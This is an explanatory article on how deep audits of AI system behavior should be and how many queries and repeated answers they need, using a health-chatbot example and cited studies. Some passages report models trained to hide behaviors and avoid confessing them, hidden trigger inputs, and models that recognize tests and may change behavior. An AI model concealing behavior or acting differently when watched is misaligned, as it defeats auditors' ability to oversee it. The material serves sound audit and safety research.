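# Depth and Sampling in Audits of AI System Behavior

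## What a behavioral audit samples, and what makes one audit deeper than another

A behavioral audit is a planned examination of what an AI system does in use, made to support a stated conclusion. Developers audit their own systems, and regulators, hired specialists and academics audit them from outside. The phrase "AI audit" often covers more than behavior. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to structured evaluations of models and of the methods behind them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends it to a company's computing hardware and governance. A behavioral audit covers only the system's behavior, and auditors examine only a sample of it.

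The auditor gives the system a query, meaning the input and any earlier conversation supplied with it, and the system generates an answer. An interaction is a whole exchange of one or more turns, with or without tools such as web search. A failure is an answer or action that breaks a standard the auditor wrote down in advance, and the grader is the person or model that decides whether one has occurred. The failure rate is the share of answers that are failures, and it is meaningful only for a stated population of queries.

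Take an invented chatbot that gives health information and handles one million conversations a month. It has three faults, none of which its owner knows about:

- A common failure, the missing warning. The chatbot suggests an over-the-counter medicine without asking what else the user takes. This happens in 2% of conversations, or 20,000 a month.
- A rare failure, the missed emergency. A user describes signs of a heart attack or stroke in a roundabout way, and the chatbot recommends waiting. This happens in one conversation in 10,000, or 100 a month.
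- A late failure, the contradiction. The chatbot gives advice that clashes with something the user mentioned at the start, such as a pregnancy, and it does so only after the tenth turn. About 50,000 conversations a month run that long and one in 50 of them contains the failure, which makes 1,000 a month.

These rates count conversations: a conversation fails if any answer in it does.

### Why behavior has to be sampled

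With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a user could write 10^60 strings of twenty words. Nearly all are nonsense, but those that make sense are still far too many to test, and each could follow any number of earlier conversations. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully understand a system with so many possible inputs from its inputs and outputs, and that evaluators must rely on heuristics to choose relevant inputs.

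Accountants sample too, but their reason is the time and money it takes to examine all the data. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, justifies some uncertainty by weighing that time and cost against the consequences of a wrong decision. An accountant who finds the uncertainty unacceptable can pay to have every invoice checked. The chatbot's auditor can't remove it that way, because even reading all one million of last month's conversations would leave out next month's.

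The other reason is that one query can produce many answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random, so two runs soon diverge. Setting the "temperature" to zero should remove chance by making the model take the most probable token every time, but the answers often still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the number of requests the server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the token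 chosen. With the order of the arithmetic fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but an outside auditor cannot usually make that change.

How much repeated answers to the same question differ depends on what the auditor measures. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put 50 real patient questions to two versions of GPT three times each and listed the clinical concepts that each answer added to the question, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. Two answers to the same question shared only about 62–65% of the concepts that either one mentioned. Answers look more consistent on coarser measures. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) ran the same patient messages through other language models twice, and the two runs agreed on whether the answer made a recommendation 88–97% of the time, depending on the model. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*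 (2026) asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, in the original wording and in five rewordings, and found the answers highly consistent in meaning overall, though the degree depended on the phrasing. These figures are not failure rates, because two answers can both be safe despite differing in most details, or differ only in a sentence that makes one of them unsafe.

An audit result therefore contains two kinds of luck: which query the auditor happened to draw, and which answer happened to come back. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separated them for language model tests, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both across many models and benchmarks under these names:

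total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of queries, and prediction variance comes from the choice of answers. When the outcome is failure or no failure, let p be the probability that a given query produces a failure on any one attempt. The data variance is then the variance of p across queries, and the prediction variance is the average of p(1 − p) across queries.

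Real systems fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, 2% of the chatbot's queries would always lead to a missing warning and the rest never would. All the variance would then be data variance, and the auditor would learn nothing by repeating a query. At the other, every query would lead to a missing warning 2% of the time. All the variance would then be prediction variance, and repeating a query would be as informative as asking a new one. Both chatbots would have a failure rate of 2% and a total variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and an auditor who asked each query only once could not tell them apart.

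### Five components of depth

People call an audit deep for several unrelated reasons, which can be separated into five choices. The auditor decides how many queries to use, how many answers to collect for each, how many turns an interaction may run, and whether to adapt later queries to earlier answers. The fifth choice, which the auditor often does not control, is the level of access: outputs only, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or internals such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while it runs).

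Three familiar kinds of audit combine these choices differently.

| | Shallow audit | Spot check | Deep adversarial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | A wide set, fixed in advance | Tens to a few hundred interactions | No fixed number; many variations on a few leads |
| Answers per query | One or a few | Usually the one on record | Many where a lead looks promising |
| Turns per interaction | Usually one | As many as the interaction had | One to many |
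| Does the auditor adapt? | No | Little; the work goes into close reading | Yes, throughout |
| Access | Usually outputs only | Outputs, sometimes reasoning | Outputs and often reasoning; sometimes internals |

The columns describe typical cases, and a real audit may fit more than one. The bird flu study collected many answers per query but used very few queries. A spot check of the health chatbot might include 200 complete conversations and so reach the eleventh turn, where the contradiction appears. For a shallow audit of 50,000 single-turn queries, the detection probability for that failure, meaning the chance of seeing at least one case, is zero however many such queries the auditor adds. Coverage is a separate measure, the share of a defined set of input types, conditions or behaviors that an audit has tested. Those 50,000 queries might span every common illness and still include no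 user over eighty.

None of these names is standard. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails. Proposed scales of depth mostly grade things other than sampling, such as access. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit lasting a few weeks with limited access, and the highest is continuous verification that could detect deliberate deception by the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, defined by access to the model and to information about it, and treats the time allowed as a further dimension. An audit could rank high on either scale with only forty queries.

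Authors define the terms for access differently, especially "grey-box". "Black-box" usually means access to inputs and outputs only, and "white-box" means full access to internals. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and records of tool use, with no view of the internals. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box access sometimes includes a model's written reasoning. Because the labels vary, readers of an audit should check its list of what the auditor could see.

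### Three aims that need different samples

An auditor may want to estimate how often failures occur, find failures, or support a decision to accept the system. These aims sound alike, and people routinely use an audit built for one as evidence for another.

Estimation requires a representative sample, meaning queries drawn at random from the use that the conclusion is about. Finding failures requires queries where failures are likely, and random sampling can hinder that. Acceptance requires a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still accept the system, and a sample that can show the true rate is below it. Factories have long treated acceptance as a separate problem. According to the statistics handbook of the American standards agency NIST, the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, "not to estimate the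 quality of the lot".

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the health chatbot's conversations at random and reads them in full. The missing warning should turn up about six times, which gives a usable estimate of its 2% rate. If the owner tolerates a rate of up to 5% for that failure, six cases in 300 also support acceptance. But the same audit has only about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999^300) of finding a missed emergency, which occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations. If the owner tolerates one in 100,000, the chatbot is ten times over the limit, yet about 97 in 100 such audits would find no missed emergencies.

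A second auditor asks a doctor to write 300 queries in which people play down the signs of a heart attack. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of these. The auditor then has about fifteen missed emergencies to show the developer, which is a very good result for an audit meant to find failures. But the 5% applies only to the doctor's queries, and it is a very poor estimate of the failure rate in real use, which is 500 times lower. Fifteen such answers may be reason enough to reject the chatbot, but a clean result would not have been enough to accept it, because it would have shown only that this doctor's queries did not trigger the failure.

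Two experts whom Krywko interviewed seem to disagree about how auditors should sample a model's behavior. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being watched. He is concerned about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes a test and may change its behavior. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objects that reading random interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both can be right, because Chiodo's proposal is meant to estimate present behavior accurately, while Steinhardt wants auditors to search for new problems.

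### Whether outputs alone are enough

Access is the most disputed of the five components, partly because outsiders get little of it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams can typically see a system's internals, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only query a system and see its outputs cannot audit it rigorously. They pointed out that the possible inputs are unlimited, so results depend heavily on which queries the auditor thought of. Such an auditor also cannot study the system's parts separately, and so cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. A developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. With access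 to internals, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a dormant capability surfaces. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) made a similar case and compared output-only testing to doing biology without a microscope.

Srivastava (2026) proves part of the argument formally in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. One result concerns models that behave badly only on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test queries but a larger share δ of real use. If an evaluator estimates the risk in real use from m random test queries, the expected error for some such model is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where L is the extra harm on a trigger input. For example, if triggers make up one in 10,000 test queries and one in ten real queries, an evaluator who draws 300 test queries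 will almost certainly see no triggers, and with L set to 1 the minimum expected error is about 2.4 percentage points.

The result is sound but narrower than it may look, because it allows real-use queries only to the evaluator with access to internals. An auditor who drew 300 real queries from the same system would expect to find about thirty triggers, even without that access. Against an adaptive evaluator, the guaranteed error in this example shrinks to about 0.002 percentage points, and Srivastava recovers a large gap only by assuming a cryptographically locked trigger.

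In experiments, access to a model's internals has helped auditors less than the 2024 argument would suggest. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and avoid confessing it. An investigator agent, a language model that conducts an audit by itself, then tried to work out what each model was hiding. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools raised that to between 52% and 58%. All three relied on outputs, using a helper model to write many varied prompts and return the results in bulk. Tools that read or altered internals helped on some of the easier models and hardly at all on others. One of them, which pushed the model's activations toward honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

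The most successful tools included writing the opening words of the model's answer and feeding it raw text with no chat format. Many public chatbots allow neither, so "outputs only" access in this experiment was still greater than the public has to those chatbots. The gains also depended on how a model had learned its behavior. They largely disappeared in models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. In models that had learned it from documents describing the behavior, the best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of runs after the same training.

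*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) offers the best case for auditing from outputs alone. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and gave GPT-6 Astra only the models' predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But these models take 25 clinical variables and return a number, so an auditor can vary each input in turn and map the whole response, which nobody can do with a chatbot. GPT-6 Astra also reported much else, and 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed the check the researchers had set in advance.

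A representative sample of the health chatbot's outputs can show how often the warning is missing, provided the outputs come from the product that patients use. Pu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the same model reached through OpenAI's programming interface, which is the route most researchers take. With GPT-5.3, the ChatGPT answers invited the user to continue in 98% of runs, against 71% through the interface, although the clinical content differed much less. Outputs cannot establish that the chatbot has no hidden trigger anywhere, and on the evidence of *AuditBench*, neither can the present tools for reading internals. Charnock and colleagues still expect deeper access to reduce the number of dangerous capabilities that evaluators miss, which is more modest and more plausible than a claim to rule out every hidden trigger.

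## Setting the number of queries

Financial auditors also have to choose a sample size when they test a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. They check a sample of payments and count the deviations, which in this case are the payments that nobody approved. The PCAOB bases the sample size on the tolerable deviation rate, the deviation rate the auditor expects to find, and the allowable risk that the sample, by chance, makes the control look better than it is. A behavioral audit needs the same three numbers, with failures in place of deviations, and its allowable risk is the risk of wrongly accepting the system.

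An auditor can also wrongly reject a sound control. The PCAOB treats this mistake as a loss of efficiency because the auditor would normally run more tests and reach the right conclusion, whereas wrongly accepting an unsound control prompts no further tests.

PCAOB's example sets a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 60. The auditor may rely on the control if the sample contains no deviations, but the risk may be too high if it contains two or more. This is because, if the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer 42% of the time. PCAOB doesn't address a single deviation. The sample would contain one or none 19% of the time, well above the 5–10% risk PCAOB mentions as typical.

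The sample size of sixty assumes a tolerable rate of 5%, which suits financial controls for reasons that rarely hold for AI systems. An unapproved payment may still be proper, and the auditor usually has other evidence about the accounts. But when a health chatbot tells someone having a stroke to wait, the failure is itself the harm, and a 5% failure rate across a million conversations would mean 50,000 failures.

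### When the audit allows no failures

Suppose a share p of conversations contain a certain failure and the auditor draws n of them independently at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep that probability at or below 5%, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean queries, the auditor can also use the rule to put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean result would have come up less than 5% of the time.

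| Failure rate | Queries for a 95% detection probability | Detection probability with 20 queries | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.2% | 100 |

A failure that occurs in 1% of queries would escape 82% of twenty-query checks, so someone who sees nothing wrong in twenty queries has learned little about it. Twenty clean queries rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

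The size of the population does not appear in the formula. The PCAOB also notes that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. An auditor needs 299 conversations whether the chatbot handles a hundred thousand a month or a hundred million. If there were only 500 conversations in all, about 225 would be enough.

The table covers one kind of failure at a time. If a system has ten unrelated faults, each in 1% of conversations, 299 queries have a 95% chance of catching any given fault but only about a 60% chance of catching all ten. Raising that to 95% takes about 525 queries.

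### What it costs to allow one or two

Inspectors use the term "acceptance number" for the most failures a sample may contain and still pass. Setting it to zero allows the smallest sample, but it also rejects many systems that deserve to pass. If the tolerable failure rate is 1%, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.2% is five times better than required, yet it would get through 299 queries without a failure only 55% of the time.

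For an acceptance number of c, the auditor finds the smallest number of queries, n, at which a system failing at exactly the tolerable rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing c or fewer failures.

| Failures allowed | Queries, tolerable rate 5% | Queries, tolerable rate 1% | Chance that a system with a 0.2% rate passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
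| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

All three plans carry the same 5% risk of accepting a system at the tolerable rate. The extra queries in the larger plans make it less likely that a good system is rejected, so the auditor needs to consider the likely failure rate when choosing a plan. 299 queries are enough if the auditor expects no failures. But if the auditor expects one failure in 500 queries, the 299-query plan, which allows none, would reject the system about half the time.

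The auditor has to choose the acceptance number before seeing any results. Suppose the auditor finds one failure in 299 queries, then extends the sample to 473 and applies the more lenient rule, which allows one failure. This gives the system a second chance to pass and raises the risk of wrongly accepting it from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential tests account for such extensions from the start.

### The inspection levels that factories use

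Factories usually look up their sample sizes in published tables. American military agencies drew up the early tables during the Second World War, and according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a version in 1974. The current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026). An inspector chooses an "acceptance quality limit" (AQL) and an inspection level, then finds the row for the size of the batch, or "lot". The tables give a sample size and an acceptance number.

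An AQL means nearly the opposite of a tolerable rate, though the two look alike. As the U.S. Department of Defense explained in *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a plan accepts the great majority of lots whose defect rate is no worse than the AQL. A supplier whose goods are 1% defective will therefore usually pass with an AQL of 1%, whereas a system that fails 1% of the time will usually be rejected with a tolerable rate of 1% and a 5% risk. A company that reports passing an inspection "at AQL 1%" has not shown that its failure rate is below 1%. NIST also describes a counterpart to the AQL for the buyer, the "lot tolerance percent defective", which is a defect rate so high that the buyer wants only a very small chance of accepting the lot.

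The inspection level sets how large a sample to take from a lot of a given size. A month of the health chatbot's conversations would be a lot of more than 500,000. For lots of that size, a copy of the table from the inspection firm QCADVISOR (2023) gives these sample sizes. The right-hand column applies the zero-failure formula to each sample size.

| Inspection level | Sample size | Upper limit on the failure rate if the sample is clean (95% confidence) |
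|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 8 | 31% |
| S-2 | 13 | 21% |
| S-3 | 50 | 5.8% |
| S-4 | 125 | 2.4% |
| I | 500 | 0.60% |
| II | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| III | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Level II is the default. *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1963) provides four special levels for cases where small samples are necessary and "large sampling risks can or must be tolerated". Many informal checks of chatbots use samples no larger than these, but the people who publish them seldom mention the risk.

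At level II, a lot of 1,000 items requires a sample of 80 and a lot of a million requires 1,250, even though lot size hardly affects what a random sample can detect. The usual justification is that a wrong decision about a large lot costs more, so it is worth paying for a better decision.

Behavioral audits fit these tables imperfectly. ISO intends them for a continuing series of lots from one production process, with rules for switching to stricter or lighter inspection as results come in. Monthly checks of an unchanged chatbot might qualify. A one-off audit is closer to the isolated lots covered by the second part of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020). That part has no inspection levels and starts from a "limiting quality", which is much closer to a tolerable rate. The tables also don't cover very low rates. The Department of Defense warned in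 1989 that its plans suit AQLs of 0.01% or higher, and not goods with only a few defects per million. The health chatbot's missed emergencies occur at exactly 0.01%, and a tolerable rate of one in 100,000 would be too low for the tables.

Under the 1963 version, inspectors sorted defects by seriousness, and the buyer could reject a whole lot if the sample contained a single critical defect, meaning one likely to endanger people. An auditor of an AI system could similarly allow a few missing warnings but no missed emergencies. The PCAOB asks financial auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number.

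### Intervals for small samples, and comparisons

An audit that finds some failures should report an interval around the failure rate. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are few. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions built around propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Suppose one chatbot had failed on a single question. The formula would put its failure rate between −3% and 10%. For a chatbot with no failures, it would give 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that 30 questions are enough to show the chatbot never fails.

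An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this by using the probability of each possible count directly. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. Its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. One failure in 30 gives an interval of 0.08% to 17%. With no failures in 30, only an upper limit is of interest, and at 95% confidence it is 9.5%. Exact intervals are somewhat wider than necessary, which is acceptable in a safety audit. They still describe only queries like those in the sample, here questions that repeat foreign propaganda.

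For the health chatbot's auditor, six missing warnings in 300 random conversations give an exact confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Measuring a rate near 2% to within one percentage point would take about 750 conversations. Halving the margin takes four times the sample, so measuring the rate to within half a point would take about 3,000.

Comparing two systems takes more queries than bounding one. The auditor now has two uncertain rates, and the difference between them is often smaller than either. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, then a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing the difference needs about

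n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

queries for each system. To distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate, that comes to about 2,300 each, or 4,600 in total, whereas 299 clean queries are enough to bound one system below 1%. Giving both systems the same queries can reduce the number, if they tend to fail on the same ones. Many published rankings of chatbots rest on far fewer.

### A published spot check of news answers

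The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the larger published checks of deployed chatbots, which the EBU organized with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded each answer for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities. Each broadcaster collected about 120 answers, the size of an ordinary spot check, for a total of 2,709. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

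If the 2,709 answers were independent random draws, the 95% interval around the 45% would be about 43% to 47%. The uncertainty about news questions in general is greater, because there were only 30 questions and answers to the same question tend to fail together. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organizers based the questions on real searches but chose the final 30 partly by how many of the broadcasters had covered each subject.

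They also left out 51 of the 2,760 planned answers because the assistant refused, the broadcaster failed to obtain an answer, or nobody graded it. The PCAOB would ordinarily have auditors treat an item they cannot examine as a deviation. Counting the 51 missing answers that way would raise the 45% only to 46%, but in a zero-failure audit of 299 queries, counting a single missing answer as a failure could change the verdict.

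With about 675 answers per assistant, the study was almost certain to show any failure that occurred in 1% of an assistant's answers to such questions. For a failure in one answer in 1,000, the chance was about 49% for a single assistant and 93% for all four together, if they shared it. For a shared failure in one answer in 10,000, the chance was only 24% across all four. These figures again treat the answers as independent, so they are optimistic. The study could not find errors that arise late in a conversation, because each question began a new chat. The organizers also had to fix the questions well in advance, which they acknowledge left less room for fast-moving stories, on which assistants are known to struggle.

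The sample was large enough to show that Gemini had significant issues more often (76% of its answers) than the other three. It couldn't establish whether Copilot (37%) or ChatGPT (36%) had them more often, because the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus five percentage points.

The BBC's comparison with its own earlier study has the same limitation. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance would not readily explain this 14-point drop, which has a margin of error of about eight points. But the EBU also reports "a small improvement" in accuracy, with the share of answers that had significant problems falling from 31% to 25%. The margin of error on that six-point drop is about seven points, so the samples are compatible with no improvement. The two studies also asked different questions, and the earlier one used paid versions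 of three of the four assistants.

### Failure rates too low to establish by testing

Each tenfold cut in the tolerable rate requires ten times as many queries. Butler and Finelli examined the consequences for software in systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers may want such systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish such rates by testing in a practical amount of time.

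Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program, and sees it run for some time without failing, should give roughly even odds that it will run for as long again. The same holds for queries. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n clean queries the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. For the health chatbot, 30,000 clean conversations are enough to put the failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But by the same reasoning, there is still about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000 conversations, which is less than a day's use.

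If the owner wants no more than one missed emergency a month, or one in a million conversations, the auditor needs a sample of about three million conversations with no missed emergencies. At five minutes each, a human grader would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. A model could grade them much faster, but it would have to recognize almost every failure. The sample would also take three months of traffic to collect, and the developer may well have changed the chatbot by then. A limit of one in 100,000 is more practical because it takes only about 300,000 conversations, or nine days of traffic. An owner with a good automated grader could manage that, but an outside auditor with a few thousand queries could not.

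The main argument for running fewer queries is that an auditor usually has some evidence about the system before the test. This may be a long record from an earlier version, separate tests of the system's parts, or a built-in rule that sends anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency services. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the test results. If the earlier evidence deserves as much weight as 200,000 clean conversations, then another 100,000 clean conversations will support an upper limit of one failure in 100,000.

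Financial auditors do something similar with a simple model that PCAOB includes in its standard:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk the auditor will accept of missing a serious misstatement in the accounts. IR is the risk that such a misstatement arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it. TD is the risk the auditor can accept that the detailed sample misses it. If AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, TD can be as high as 33%. By analogy, for a chatbot with a tolerable failure rate of 1%, raising the acceptable risk from 5% to 33% would reduce the zero-failure sample from 299 queries to about 110. The PCAOB cautions that the model is not meant to include every factor, and the inputs are the auditor's judgments.

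Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion is then only as good as that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that prior evidence and test results could be combined, but argued that anyone who ends up confident of an extremely low failure rate must have been very confident before the test began.

Butler and Finelli identified a related problem with backup systems. Suppose the health chatbot misses an emergency in one conversation in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000 of the chatbot's mistakes. Together they would miss an emergency in one conversation in a million. But an auditor who has tested the filter only on ordinary conversations does not know how often it misses the chatbot's mistakes, because the roundabout wording that misleads the chatbot may also mislead the filter. If the filter misses one in ten of those mistakes, the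 combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. To show that the filter misses no more than one in 1,000, the auditor would need to test it on about 3,000 of the chatbot's mistakes, and collecting those from ordinary use would again take about three million conversations.

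## Asking the same query more than once

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor asks each query once. That is enough to estimate an overall failure rate, but it gives little information about any single query, because a chatbot may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. The per-query failure probability is the chance that a given query produces a failure on any one attempt. If that probability is p, the chance of at least one failure in k independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

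| Per-query failure probability | Chance of a failure in 5 answers | In 150 answers | In 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 63% |

If an auditor asks the same query five times and the behavior being tested for never appears, its probability per query could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 150 answers, all without the behavior.

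Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a health chatbot, in much the same words, whether a heavy left arm is anything to worry about, and the chatbot tells 1% of them to wait. An auditor who asks five times will probably see only good answers, even though ten people a month are told to wait.

### Five answers against 150

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much is missed when a model answers each query only a few times. They used all 5,694 queries in AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on the risks named in regulations and company policies. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, each answered every query five times, and then 150 times in a separate run. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers as safe or unsafe.

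| | Qwen, 5 answers | Qwen, 150 answers | Gemma, 5 answers | Gemma, 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Queries with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The failure rate barely changed in the longer run, but the number of queries with at least one observed failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 queries with no failures in five Qwen answers, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the longer run, as did 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) for Gemma. These queries fail so rarely that they add little to the overall rate. A statement such as "the model failed on 771 queries" therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how many answers each query received.

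Sampling 150 answers to every clean query would take a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether they could predict which queries were worth the extra sampling. They trained a statistical model on the five-answer results, using the wording and meaning of each query, and ranked the clean queries by predicted risk. In the top tenth for Qwen, 201 of 493 queries later failed, 2.54 times the rate expected from a random choice. For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, 1.87 times the random rate.

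Much simpler methods did nearly as well as the trained model. Ranking the clean queries by how similar in meaning they were to queries that had already failed gave 2.40 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. Both figures fall within the trained model's confidence intervals. Picking the longest queries first worked for Gemma (1.64) but did worse than random for Qwen (0.82).

Even the best ranking left about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures outside the top tenth, so a low predicted risk does not show that a query is safe. Both models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the ranking may work differently on other benchmarks or in real use. One author graded 200 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with it on 80%. The grader missed 24% of the answers that the author counted as failures, and the author disagreed with 19% of those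 the grader flagged.

Luo and Gowda (2026) concluded in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* that about three answers per query reveal most of the observable failures. But they collected at most five answers per query, so they were very unlikely to see failures that take hundreds of attempts to appear.

### One answer against 10,000

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, stated plainly and with no attempt to get around the models' safeguards. They first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, at temperature zero, and then 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1, which leaves the randomness in.

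| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per query also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B until each query had about 1,000 answers, and on more queries after that. An auditor who collected only 100 answers per query would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone concerned about very rare failures.

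The right-hand column counts a query if even one of its 10,000 answers was judged harmful, so a model could reach 74% even if well under 1% of its answers were harmful. Over that many answers, even occasional grading mistakes add to the total. The comparison also changes both the number of answers and how they are generated, greedily or at random.

For any single query, the chance of having seen no failure shrinks exponentially with the number of answers sampled. Across a set of queries, the number that have failed at least once often grows much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces this to variation in failure probability between queries. Many queries have a probability close to zero, and their first failures keep appearing long after the other queries have failed.

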